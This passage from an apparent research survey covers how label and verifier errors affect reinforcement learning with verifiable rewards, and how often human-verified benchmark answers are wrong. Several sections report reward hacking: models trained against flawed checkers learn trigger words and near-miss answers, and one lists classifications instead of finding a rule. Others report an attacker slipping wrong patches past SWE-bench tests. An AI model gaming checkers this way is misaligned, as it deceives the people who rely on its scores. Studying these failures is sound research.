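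If a labeller flips every label at random with probability $e$, both rates equal $e$ and

$$J = 1-2e$$

Flipping 10% of labels leaves 80% of the signal, flipping 30% leaves 40%, and flipping half leaves nothing.

The common training algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the group's labels, $\sigma$, which label errors change. Rad and colleagues show that the average gap between correct and incorrect solutions is then $J/\sigma$. In a large group with a quarter of its solutions correct, the gap is 2.31 with perfect labels, 1.57 with the error rates above, and 1.45 if the false positive and false negative rates are swapped. False positives therefore slow learning slightly more than false negatives on problems the model mostly gets wrong, and slightly less on problems it mostly gets right.

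A developer who knows both rates can undo the shrinkage. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. One replaces each label with a number whose average equals the true reward. For the rates above, it subtracts 0.1 from the label and divides by 0.7, which turns a label of 1 into about 1.29 and a label of 0 into about −0.14. The other correction needs only the false-negative rate.

### Slower learning or a worse model

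Shrinking every difference sounds harmless, because more training could make up for it. Rad and colleagues worked this out for a simplified model that either solves a problem or doesn't. If $b$ is the probability of an incorrect solution and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive, so incorrect solutions die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. The researchers summarize this as "rate, not fate" and estimate that training with J at 0.5 takes about twice as long as with perfect labels. Their formulas imply a larger slowdown late in training. With perfect labels, doubling the training time cuts the remaining share of incorrect solutions to a quarter, but with any false negatives it only halves that share. If the developer has a fixed budget, the delay can therefore result in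 a worse model.

The group tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs. The model improved when J was above zero and got worse when J was below zero. But according to Gupta and Joshi, runs with J at 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Runs with clean labels scored 20.8. Training lasted two passes through the data, which was too short to tell whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

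*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more encouraging. It varied both error rates between 5% and 50% while training on programming problems and recorded the best average test-suite reward in each run. These are the runs in which the two rates were equal:

| Both error rates | J | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.892 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.899 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.869 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.851 |
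| 50% | 0 | 0.781 |

Most of the signal can disappear before the score changes much. However, taking the best point of each run favors the noisy runs, because a model may peak and then decline. Nearly every setting also has only one run. In this design, swapping the two rates should make no difference on average, yet some swapped pairs differ by as much as 0.026. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper for the advice to avoid false positives first, but according to the paper, the sweep does not establish a general preference.

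How errors are distributed within a group also matters. In the same paper, Gupta and Joshi report that flipping all the labels in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than two points, while flipping 10% of individual labels lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. One likely reason is that a group of eight correct solutions should not change the model, but if the labeller flips one label, the algorithm gives that solution a score of −2.65 and pushes the model away from a correct answer. Flipping all eight labels keeps them equal, so it does no harm.

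The survey also describes large differences between models. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (Lv et al., 2025), training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions raised Qwen2.5-7B from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4. In another study, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study trained for a fixed number of passes and penalised the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. With such a penalty, training settles at a balance that depends on J, so longer training may not close the gap.

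### Why wrong votes can cancel

When majority voting picks a wrong answer, it rewards every solution that shares that answer, so its errors aren't random. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that these errors can still cancel out, because the model learns from many problems at once.

Each problem's labels produce a small change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training adds up the changes for a batch of problems and applies the total. Because all the problems share these parameters, what a model learns about one problem comes mostly from the others. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own labels caused less than 0.4% of the change in two Qwen3 models' output on that problem. The first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 problems with a wrong vote. The total update still made correct solutions more likely on an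 estimated 82% of them.

Wilson and colleagues split the update from majority votes into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

$G_{\text{true}}$ is the update that true labels would produce from the same solutions. The shrinkage, $\beta$, is the fraction of that update that is missing when the votes are used as labels, and it acts much like a lower learning rate. The misdirection, $E_\perp$, is the part of the vote-based update perpendicular to the true update, and it changes what the model learns. For random flips at rate $e$, the shrinkage averages $2e$, which agrees with $J = 1-2e$, and the misdirection averages to zero.

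Whether misdirection averages out in other cases depends on how the errors add up. If 400 wrong labels each push the model one unit in unrelated directions, the total push is only about 20 units, because most of them cancel. If they all push the same way, the total is 400. The researchers call errors that share a direction coherent. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the $B$ problems in a batch that have a wrong vote, $s_e$ and $s_g$ the typical sizes of the errors and of the true updates, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ the average alignment between pairs of each. The size of the misdirection relative to the true update, $R$, is then given by

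$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Suppose 20% of problems have wrong votes, errors and true updates are equally large, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to what the group measured on problems with a correct vote. The formula gives these values of $R$:

| Problems in the batch | Unrelated errors ($\rho_e$ = 0) | Coherent errors ($\rho_e$ = 0.02) |
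|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32% | 35% |
| 500 | 13% | 23% |
| 5,000 | 4% | 20% |

Larger batches reduce the effect of unrelated errors towards zero, however common they are, but they can't reduce the effect of coherent errors below a floor, which is 20% in this case. A misconception about discounts would do limited damage if it affected only the shirt problem, but it could do lasting damage if it appeared in hundreds of problems.

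#### Measurements on five models

The group measured the update directions on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each solution, they stored a compressed version of the resulting change, then combined these changes using different sets of labels. They compared the combined updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

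Even with true labels, updates from two different sets of problems matched only moderately, with cosines from 0.37 to 0.84 depending on the model. Updates from votes matched those from true labels about as well, with cosines from 0.36 to 0.83. After a correction for the limited number of problems, the estimated cosine between vote and true-label updates was about 1 for all five models, with a margin of up to 0.08 for the Llama models.

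They also flipped the same share of true labels for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. One set of flips was random. The other followed a shared rule that marked the longest correct solutions incorrect and the shortest incorrect ones correct, which rewarded brevity on every problem. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true update, and values above 1 come from estimation error:

| Labels flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
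|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

This is strong evidence that the error rate alone doesn't determine the direction of learning. Coherence doesn't fully determine it either, because a learned reward model's errors were about as coherent as the shared rule's, yet its cosine was 0.98. A shared error presumably does little harm when most of it points along the true update.

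The main comparison left out problems on which the model's solutions were all correct or all incorrect, because true labels provide no training signal there. Votes can still provide one, and it is wrong when every solution is incorrect. When the omitted problems were included for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but misdirection in the batch of 256 problems rose from 43% to 75% of the size of the true update. Cancellation may therefore require larger batches than the main comparison suggests.

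#### Where the match stops

Wilson and colleagues stress that the match holds only for a single update from a given state of the model and doesn't make two whole training runs equivalent. After 20 steps of training with votes, Qwen3-4B-Base's single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 with true labels. The accuracy of its most common answer among 64 attempts had risen by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9. Training with votes made the model give its most common answer more reliably, but did much less to correct that answer when it was wrong.

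Doubling the batch size didn't close the gap. The group suspected that small errors build up from one step to the next. Over the nine steps they measured, they did accumulate slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The runs lasted only 26 steps, so they don't conflict with the later collapse that He and colleagues observed on large datasets.

### Training on the model's own wrong answers

Zhu and Kang (2026) tested a harsher case in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They replaced the reference answers to mathematics problems with wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then trained the same model to match them.

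The dataset came from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), where a model trained entirely on supposedly wrong answers scored within 5% of one trained on correct answers when both were tested on MATH-500. When Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the wrong answers, eight turned out to be correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one on file, and in other cases the checker missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, then had a checker and a GPT-5 judge look for matches. They removed 16.4% of the examples and found no remaining judging errors in a final sample of 100. This left 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers.

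After three passes through these problems, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Mixtures of wrong and correct references caused smaller losses, averaging 1.5 points with 10% wrong, compared with 9.8 when all were wrong. Given several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong answers solved fewer problems than it had before training.

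During training, this model earned 149% more reward than the one trained on correct answers, because it could easily reproduce mistakes it already tended to make. Its outputs also became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. Critics of self-labels fear this feedback, although here the researchers supplied fixed wrong answers instead of letting the model choose new labels as it trained.

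The J formula fails in this experiment. A correct solution can't match a wrong reference answer, so the false-negative rate is 100% and J can't be above zero. The simple theory therefore predicts that accuracy should fall towards zero. Instead, with one attempt per problem, the model did slightly better than before training. Solutions that matched the wrong answers also tended to be complete and properly boxed, so the model probably learned a useful habit along with the mistakes. Replacing the reference answers with random numbers did much more damage and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started.

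Zhu and Kang also tested whether five modified algorithms could repair training when half the references were wrong. One was the correction by Cai and colleagues that needs only the false-negative rate, and Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rates. None of the five consistently beat the ordinary algorithm, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below the ordinary algorithm trained on clean data. This fits the distinction between shrinkage and misdirection, since a correction for random errors can restore the size of the signal but can't remove a preference for particular wrong answers.

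#### Do the two studies conflict?

The titles of the two papers suggest opposite conclusions, but the experiments varied different things:

| | Wilson and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Source of wrong labels | Current model's majority vote | Fixed wrong answers from the original model |
| Problems with a wrong label | About two-thirds at the first step | 10% to 100%, set by the researchers |
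| Exposure to the problems | One short run of 26 steps | Three full passes |
| Main measurement | Direction of individual updates | Accuracy after training |

Gupta and Joshi reconcile Zhu and Kang's results with the studies of random flips by distinguishing errors that follow the model's own mistakes from random ones. This distinction doesn't explain the results of Wilson and colleagues, whose wrong votes also came from the model. There is no conflict when every reference answer is wrong, because no correct labels remain to outweigh the errors. When 10% to 50% of the answers are wrong, the results are hard to reconcile. If the errors cancelled out, the model should have learned more slowly but still ended close to the clean result, yet Zhu and Kang saw no further improvement after three passes.

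Training repeatedly on the same problems may explain this. Wilson and colleagues suggest that errors could accumulate in that case, but they didn't test it. They did test outdated labels, using the original model's votes to label a later model's solutions. These votes were nearly as accurate as current ones but produced only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for current votes. Most of the difference was shrinkage, so outdated labels alone would explain slow learning better than a permanently lower score. A decisive experiment would train two models for several passes, one with fixed votes and the other with refreshed votes of equal accuracy.

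In both papers, the model trained on true labels did better, so their practical findings are closer than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang also found that human errors harm training. They corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset of questions about databases, for which people had written the reference queries. Five larger models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

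### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A random error gives the model nothing to aim for, because no behaviour makes it more likely. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on a property of the problem or solution, such as its format. They trained models on sums of long decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the right answer, and added one error at a time to an otherwise perfect checker. After 500 steps, the models solved these percentages of new problems on a single attempt:

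| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of incorrect answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects solutions in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any solution with a certain harmless word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
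| Accepts any solution with a word tied to a failing method | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The researchers say random errors delay learning but lead to similar final performance. That fits Qwen3-1.7B, but OLMo3-7B ended 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers.

Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every solution written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A checker that rejects correct answers to an entire class of problems would do more harm, since the model would have no way to earn a reward on those problems.

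False positives that a model can trigger are more dangerous. When the checker accepted approximate answers, it was accepting nearly all incorrect ones by about step 50. Almost every solution then earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from. Egashira and colleagues call this a plateau. J had fallen almost to zero by this stage, as the theory describes, but measuring J before training would not have predicted the plateau.

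The collapses in the bottom row are harder to reconcile with the theory. The checker still accepted every correct answer, so the false-negative rate was zero and J could never become negative. Suppose that in a group of eight solutions, the three with the trigger word are all incorrect and two of the five without it are correct. The checker rewards all three solutions with the word but only two of the five without it. Training therefore favours the method that goes with the word, even though only the other method produces correct answers. The J formula doesn't capture this because it uses the same acceptance rate for all incorrect solutions.

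To predict which triggers cause a collapse, the group defined a trigger's conditional advantage:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of solutions containing trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is how far solution $y$ scores above or below its group under true labels. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, because rewarding them reinforced bad methods. Common triggers with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training before they did any harm.

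A checker with a lower error rate can even do more damage. In another test, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, so it made fewer false positives at the start than when it accepted them on both sides. The models still scored lower, especially OLMo3-7B, probably because the rewards pushed them towards overestimates or underestimates.

With a perfect checker on one step in ten, most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. The models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. All these errors were artificial, which allowed the researchers to isolate their effects, but the results provide little evidence of how common such triggers are in real checkers.

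### Judges and natural checkers

Language-model judges have weaknesses of this kind. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly after the model learned to produce a kind of worthless output that the judge accepted. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of solutions gives only a rough indication of how training against it will go. According to Egashira and colleagues, *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges that can see the reference answer, found that training with more accurate judges tended to produce better mathematics models. Gupta and Joshi also report a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the trained model worse than when it started, while those with 92% or more improved it.

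On a test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62. Qwen models still learned from labels with random errors and a much lower J, so these judges' mistakes probably did something other than weaken the training signal. Raising accuracy from 81% to 92% won't always make a judge safe, because a more accurate judge could still have one weakness that a model learns to trigger.

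Answer-matching checkers mostly make false negatives, which this evidence suggests are less harmful than false positives, but these errors still hurt training. In the survey's figures for *TinyV*, a model trained with an ordinary checker scored 51.8, compared with 54.5 when a small language model was added to identify correct answers the checker had rejected. Some false positives are also fairly harmless. In one programming study, weak test suites inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and the model didn't learn to produce more of the incorrect programs that passed the tests.

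From 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of label error determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, while the error rate affects how much is lost in each case. They also warn that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, and several central results came from a single run.

Qwen models may be unusually robust to wrong rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether this reflects behaviors learned in earlier training, leaked test problems or a stronger starting model. Llama-3.1-8B's collapse at 30% flipped rewards and OLMo3-7B's larger loss from random false negatives also suggest that other models are less robust. The claim that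 random errors only slow learning is therefore much better supported for Qwen models than for others.

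## How far human-verified labels can be trusted

Every experiment on label errors needs clean labels for comparison, and researchers usually get them from answers that people have checked. "Human-verified" means that somebody wrote an answer and perhaps somebody else reviewed it, but it doesn't specify how often those answers are wrong. The workers who re-solved GSM8K problems still disagreed on 1.7% of them after the first round of repairs. Auditors of newer and harder datasets have reported much higher figures, but many of them looked mainly at items that models had failed, so their figures can't be taken as error rates for the whole dataset.

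### Why errors gather among a strong model's failures

Suppose a test has 1,000 problems and 50 of the stored answers are wrong. A model that can solve 90% of problems will fail 95 of the 950 sound ones. It will also fail nearly all of the other 50, because a correct answer won't match the stored one and an incorrect answer is unlikely to match it by accident. That makes 145 failures, and the stored answers are to blame for 50 of them, or 34%. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong stored answers and $a$ is the share of problems the model can really solve, wrong stored answers cause this share of its failures:

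$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)(1-a)}$$

With 5% of the stored answers wrong, models of different strength produce these results:

| Problems the model can solve | Measured score | Failures per 1,000 | Failures caused by wrong stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 525 | 10% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 145 | 34% |
| 99% | 94.1% | about 60 | 84% |

An auditor who reads only the problems the last model failed will find a fault in most of them, although 95% of the dataset is sound. Reading failures finds errors quickly but overestimates how common they are in the dataset. Builders who keep only the problems that current models fail introduce the same bias from the start.

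Such an audit also tends to miss wrong labels that match the models' own mistakes. Suppose the stored answer to the shirt problem is $48. A model that undoes a 20% discount by adding 20% passes, so no auditor reads the item and the error stays. The audit tends to remove the errors that models don't share, so the errors that remain are more like the models' own. This weakens the main reason to pay for human labels, which is that their errors differ from the model's.

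### Programming tasks and their hidden tests

SWE-bench collects programming tasks from 12 open-source software projects. Each task starts from an issue reported on GitHub, and its tests come from the change that fixed the issue. The model is given the issue and the old code but not the tests. In 2024, engineers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

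It then describes a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require details that a correct solution need not share. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests cover behaviour that the description leaves out. One description reports only a missing root in a modular equation, but the original change also fixed two other issues, and the tests cover all three. The remaining seven had miscellaneous faults.

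The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. That is a minimum, because the engineers did not examine the other 362 tasks, but 59.4% would be a poor estimate for the whole set. The result is still bad for a human-verified dataset, since all 82 tasks had passed the review by three experts.

A pass on a faulty task doesn't show much either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes for Django, the software it was working on. A label from such a test depends partly on whether the model saw the original fix during training.

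Tests that check too little cause the opposite error, accepting programs that are wrong. HumanEval and MBPP are older sets of short programming exercises. The EvalPlus project expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, which lowered models' pass rates by up to 28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi. They also report that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong. But extended tests can reject correct programs. When researchers inspected MBPP programs that passed the original tests but failed an extended suite, only about half were wrong.

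These gaps remain even after engineers' review. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, an attacker that kept revising its attempts got a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. This shows how much room a model in training would have to exploit the tests, but it isn't the benchmark's false-positive rate, because ordinary solutions don't come from this kind of search. Language models then wrote extra tests to repair the suites, but 61.9% of the time those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

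When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It retracted that advice later in 2026, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. Software agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, which marked 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of all 731). Engineers, five to a task, marked 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's own estimate is about 30%. Unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, this estimate describes the whole public set, provided that the filter missed few faults among the 445 tasks it let through.

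The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. Engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. A model's failures don't reveal these faults, so the true share could be even higher. The scores also suggest this. The best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, and if 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The tests may have been weak, or the model may have guessed what the author wanted or remembered the original code.

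### Answers that experts wrote

Mathematics problems with a single answer avoid most of the trouble with test suites, but the answer on record can still be wrong. FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of original problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about one in 20 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024).

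That figure did not last. A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that the institute believed most of these errors were real. A month later, after checking the flags, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of problems. The change log in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of 350. The rate was about 43% in the main set and 38% among the 50 hardest problems.

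The early sample was random, so selection can't explain the jump from 5% to 42%. Part of it may come from problems added after 2024, or from a stricter idea of what needs correcting. The second reviewers may also have missed errors. A reviewer who would need days to solve a problem from scratch will probably read the author's solution instead, and may repeat the author's mistake. A random sample gives an accurate error rate only if the people checking it can detect the errors. By 2026, reviewers had models that could work through the problems, and OpenAI likewise says better models have made faults in programming tasks easier to detect.

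#### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has produced alarming figures that are easy to misread. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) put all 2,500 questions through review by outside experts, comparison with several models' answers, and a final decision by their own experts at Alibaba. Only 668 passed unchanged. The group revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

Fewer than 73% of the answers are invalid, because the group counted a question as revised even if it had corrected only the explanation that comes with the answer, which has no effect on scoring. "Uncertain" often means that the reviewers lacked the expertise or could not agree. Among the 1,832 questions that did not pass at first, about half the stored answers were valid. In mathematics, 36.8% were invalid and few were in doubt, whereas in physics the reviewers couldn't decide about roughly two-thirds or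 more. In an earlier audit in July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

On the questions whose wording or answer changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and other models gained about as much. Zhai and colleagues also found that models were more confident on questions once the group had repaired their faulty wording, and they take this as support for the revisions. That support is weaker than it looks, because some of the agreement between models and the new answers comes from the revision process. The group used models' answers to find suspicious questions and models' suggestions as additional evidence when repairing them.

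One revision shows how much judgement goes into a correction. The question was about speculative decoding, where one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The task was to give the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was less than 1, because the two copies run through different hardware routines, which causes small numerical differences. The revised answer is exactly 1, which matches the theory, though an engineer could defend the original.

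#### Six physics benchmarks

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, sorted apparent failures by cause. Faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed questions in their own subfields. If the question was badly posed or its stored answer was wrong, they called it a benchmark error. If both were sound and the model's answer was right, the grading program was at fault. Only the remaining cases were the model's errors. On four benchmarks, they reviewed just the questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong:

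| Benchmark | Failed questions | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The first row is almost exactly what the arithmetic predicts for a strong model and a flawed dataset. It also shows that at least 86 of the 202 physics questions the group used (43%) are faulty, since that count leaves out any faulty questions the model passed.

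Removing those 86 questions raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7%, nearly all because of the smaller denominator. The model went from about 95 correct answers out of 202 to about 91 out of 116. It is fair to leave out faulty questions that counted against the model. But the group did not check the questions the model had passed, and any faulty ones among them still count in its favour, so the corrected score is better treated as a generous estimate.

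On the other two benchmarks, the reviewers read every question in their sample, regardless of the model's answer. CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions on condensed matter theory, all written by expert researchers. The reviewers repaired 29 and dropped one, an error rate of 60% that is not a result of selection. In CritPt, a set of research-level questions, they found faults in 21 of the 56 they had the expertise to review.

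Many of these faults are omissions. One CritPt question asks for the lowest energy of a well-known model of a magnet but doesn't state which of two conventions for spin applies, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. A specialist might guess which convention the author meant, but a checker will always reject answers that use the other one.

CritPt also shows that outsiders can check little when the official answers are secret. The reviewers had no access to those answers, so they worked out their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against the reviewers' answers on the 56 questions, before any repairs. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published a score of 32.3% for the same model on 70 questions. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. They may be right, but without the official answers nobody can tell a bad grading program from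 a bad answer key. The reviewers also read models' responses, which could have biased some of them towards the model's answer.

#### When the model disagrees with the label

A developer can't assume the model is right whenever it disagrees with the label, even though a failed question in the physics table was very rarely the model's fault. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) examined such disagreements in four datasets where people had labelled whether a text agrees with its source. Several models relabelled 160 examples from each dataset, and two of the researchers settled the cases where the models' joint verdict differed from the original label. The researchers saw neither label while judging, so that the models' verdict wouldn't sway them.

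| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Share of disagreements where the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

When the models disputed a label, the original label was right in most cases in three of the four datasets. The models were older and weaker than GPT-5.6-Sol, and the tasks leave more room for opinion. But when the models were more than 95% sure, over two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. The researchers did not re-read examples where the models agreed with the label, so the datasets' error rates are again minimums.

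### What a correct answer shows about the reasoning

Even a perfect answer key shows little about how someone reached an answer. The explanations in Humanity's Last Exam, which people supplied, illustrate this. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check by Zhai and colleagues, 59.6% had a valid answer and 65.9% had an invalid explanation. Those shares add up to 125.5%, so at least 25.5% of the questions had both. In chemistry the minimum is 37.6%. Zhai and colleagues also count missing steps and misleading notation as faults, so many of these explanations may be careless but basically sound.

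Models can learn to get right answers without doing the reasoning. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark in which the model is supposed to find a logical rule that sorts examples into classes, but the checker tests only whether each example is in the right class. Models trained with rewards from checkers instead listed the class of each example, and one model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks. Every label was accurate about the final answer, but a verifier trained on those labels would not learn to score a rule above a list.

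A final-answer label can also hide how much of a solution is correct. One physics question in the study by Ansari and colleagues calls for the sum of three numbers known as symmetry factors. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead. The label "incorrect" is accurate, but it doesn't show that the model did the hard part correctly and made a mistake only in the last step.

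#### Labels for single steps

Step labels were supposed to fix both problems. The best-known set is PRM800K, which has about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in model-written solutions to MATH problems. OpenAI released it in 2023 with the paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which found that a verifier trained on step labels picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final-answer labels. ProcessBench, a later test set, measures how well verifiers find the first mistake in a solution. The experts who labelled it found mistakes in some solutions with correct final answers, more often on harder problems.

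People find steps harder to label than answers. A widely repeated claim is that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong. Gupta and Joshi repeat it and credit *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper about building a model for mathematics, not an audit of PRM800K. The figure therefore deserves much less weight than the counts from SWE-bench or FrontierMath, and is best treated as a warning that the labels are noisy.

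Even a low error rate adds up over a long solution. If 2% of step labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a ten-step solution has an 18% chance of containing at least one wrong label. If 20% are wrong, the chance is 89%. Real errors probably cluster in difficult solutions, so fewer solutions would contain a wrong label, but those solutions would contain more of them on average.

Verifiers trained to judge steps have also learned less about logic than their designers hoped. In one experiment in the survey, a model trained against such a verifier lost 43% of its gain in reward when its solutions were rephrased. Rephrasing doesn't change the mathematics, so the verifier had rewarded much of the style too.

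#### Grading whole proofs

A proof has to be graded on its argument, not just its conclusion. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that $n^2+n$ is even for every whole number $n$, and a model tests $n$ from 1 to 4 and concludes that the claim is true. The conclusion is right, but the solution deserves no credit because it checks only four cases. A correct proof would factor $n^2+n$ into $n(n+1)$ and use the fact that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even.

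A human or model grader therefore has to read the whole argument. For example, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) uses one prompt that instructs a model grader to stop at the first step that is false or doesn't follow. Another prompt gives the model the role of a coordinator at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who must reject a proof for a missing case, an unjustified key claim, a theorem used without checking its conditions, or a proof of something other than the question.

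Graders, especially tired ones, can easily miss some of these faults because each statement sounds familiar. Ansari and colleagues describe a question about a projectile that explodes in flight. GPT-5.6-Sol applied the standard rule for the motion of the centre of mass to the places where the fragments landed. The rule is correct, but the fragments can land at different times, so their landing places don't describe the system at any one moment.

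Other items on the list require judgment. How much justification a key claim needs depends on the reader, so two competent graders can disagree about the same proof without either making a mistake. DeepSeek's experts could score a proof 0.5 if it fell between correct and incorrect. When graders must choose one or the other, the error rate of their labels depends partly on how strict the standard is. A developer who collects proof labels from two groups of experts should check that the groups agree before treating either set as the truth.

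### Formal proof and the statement it proves

A proof checker such as Lean removes disagreement about steps, so human error can enter only through the formal statement or the software around the checker. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof and needs checking only once, however many proofs are attempted. Proof-checker labels are the strongest available for mathematical reasoning, but a person or machine can still make mistakes when translating a problem into Lean.

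A translation error can make a Lean statement impossible to prove. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers can't go below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The identity $(a-b)+b=a$ is therefore false when translated directly for natural numbers, because with $a=3$ and $b=5$ the left side is 5. No model can prove it, and the benchmark will mark every attempt as a failure. A translation error can also make a statement too easy to prove. If a translator types the conditions on a number $n$ as "greater than 5 and less than 3", no such number exists, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about it.

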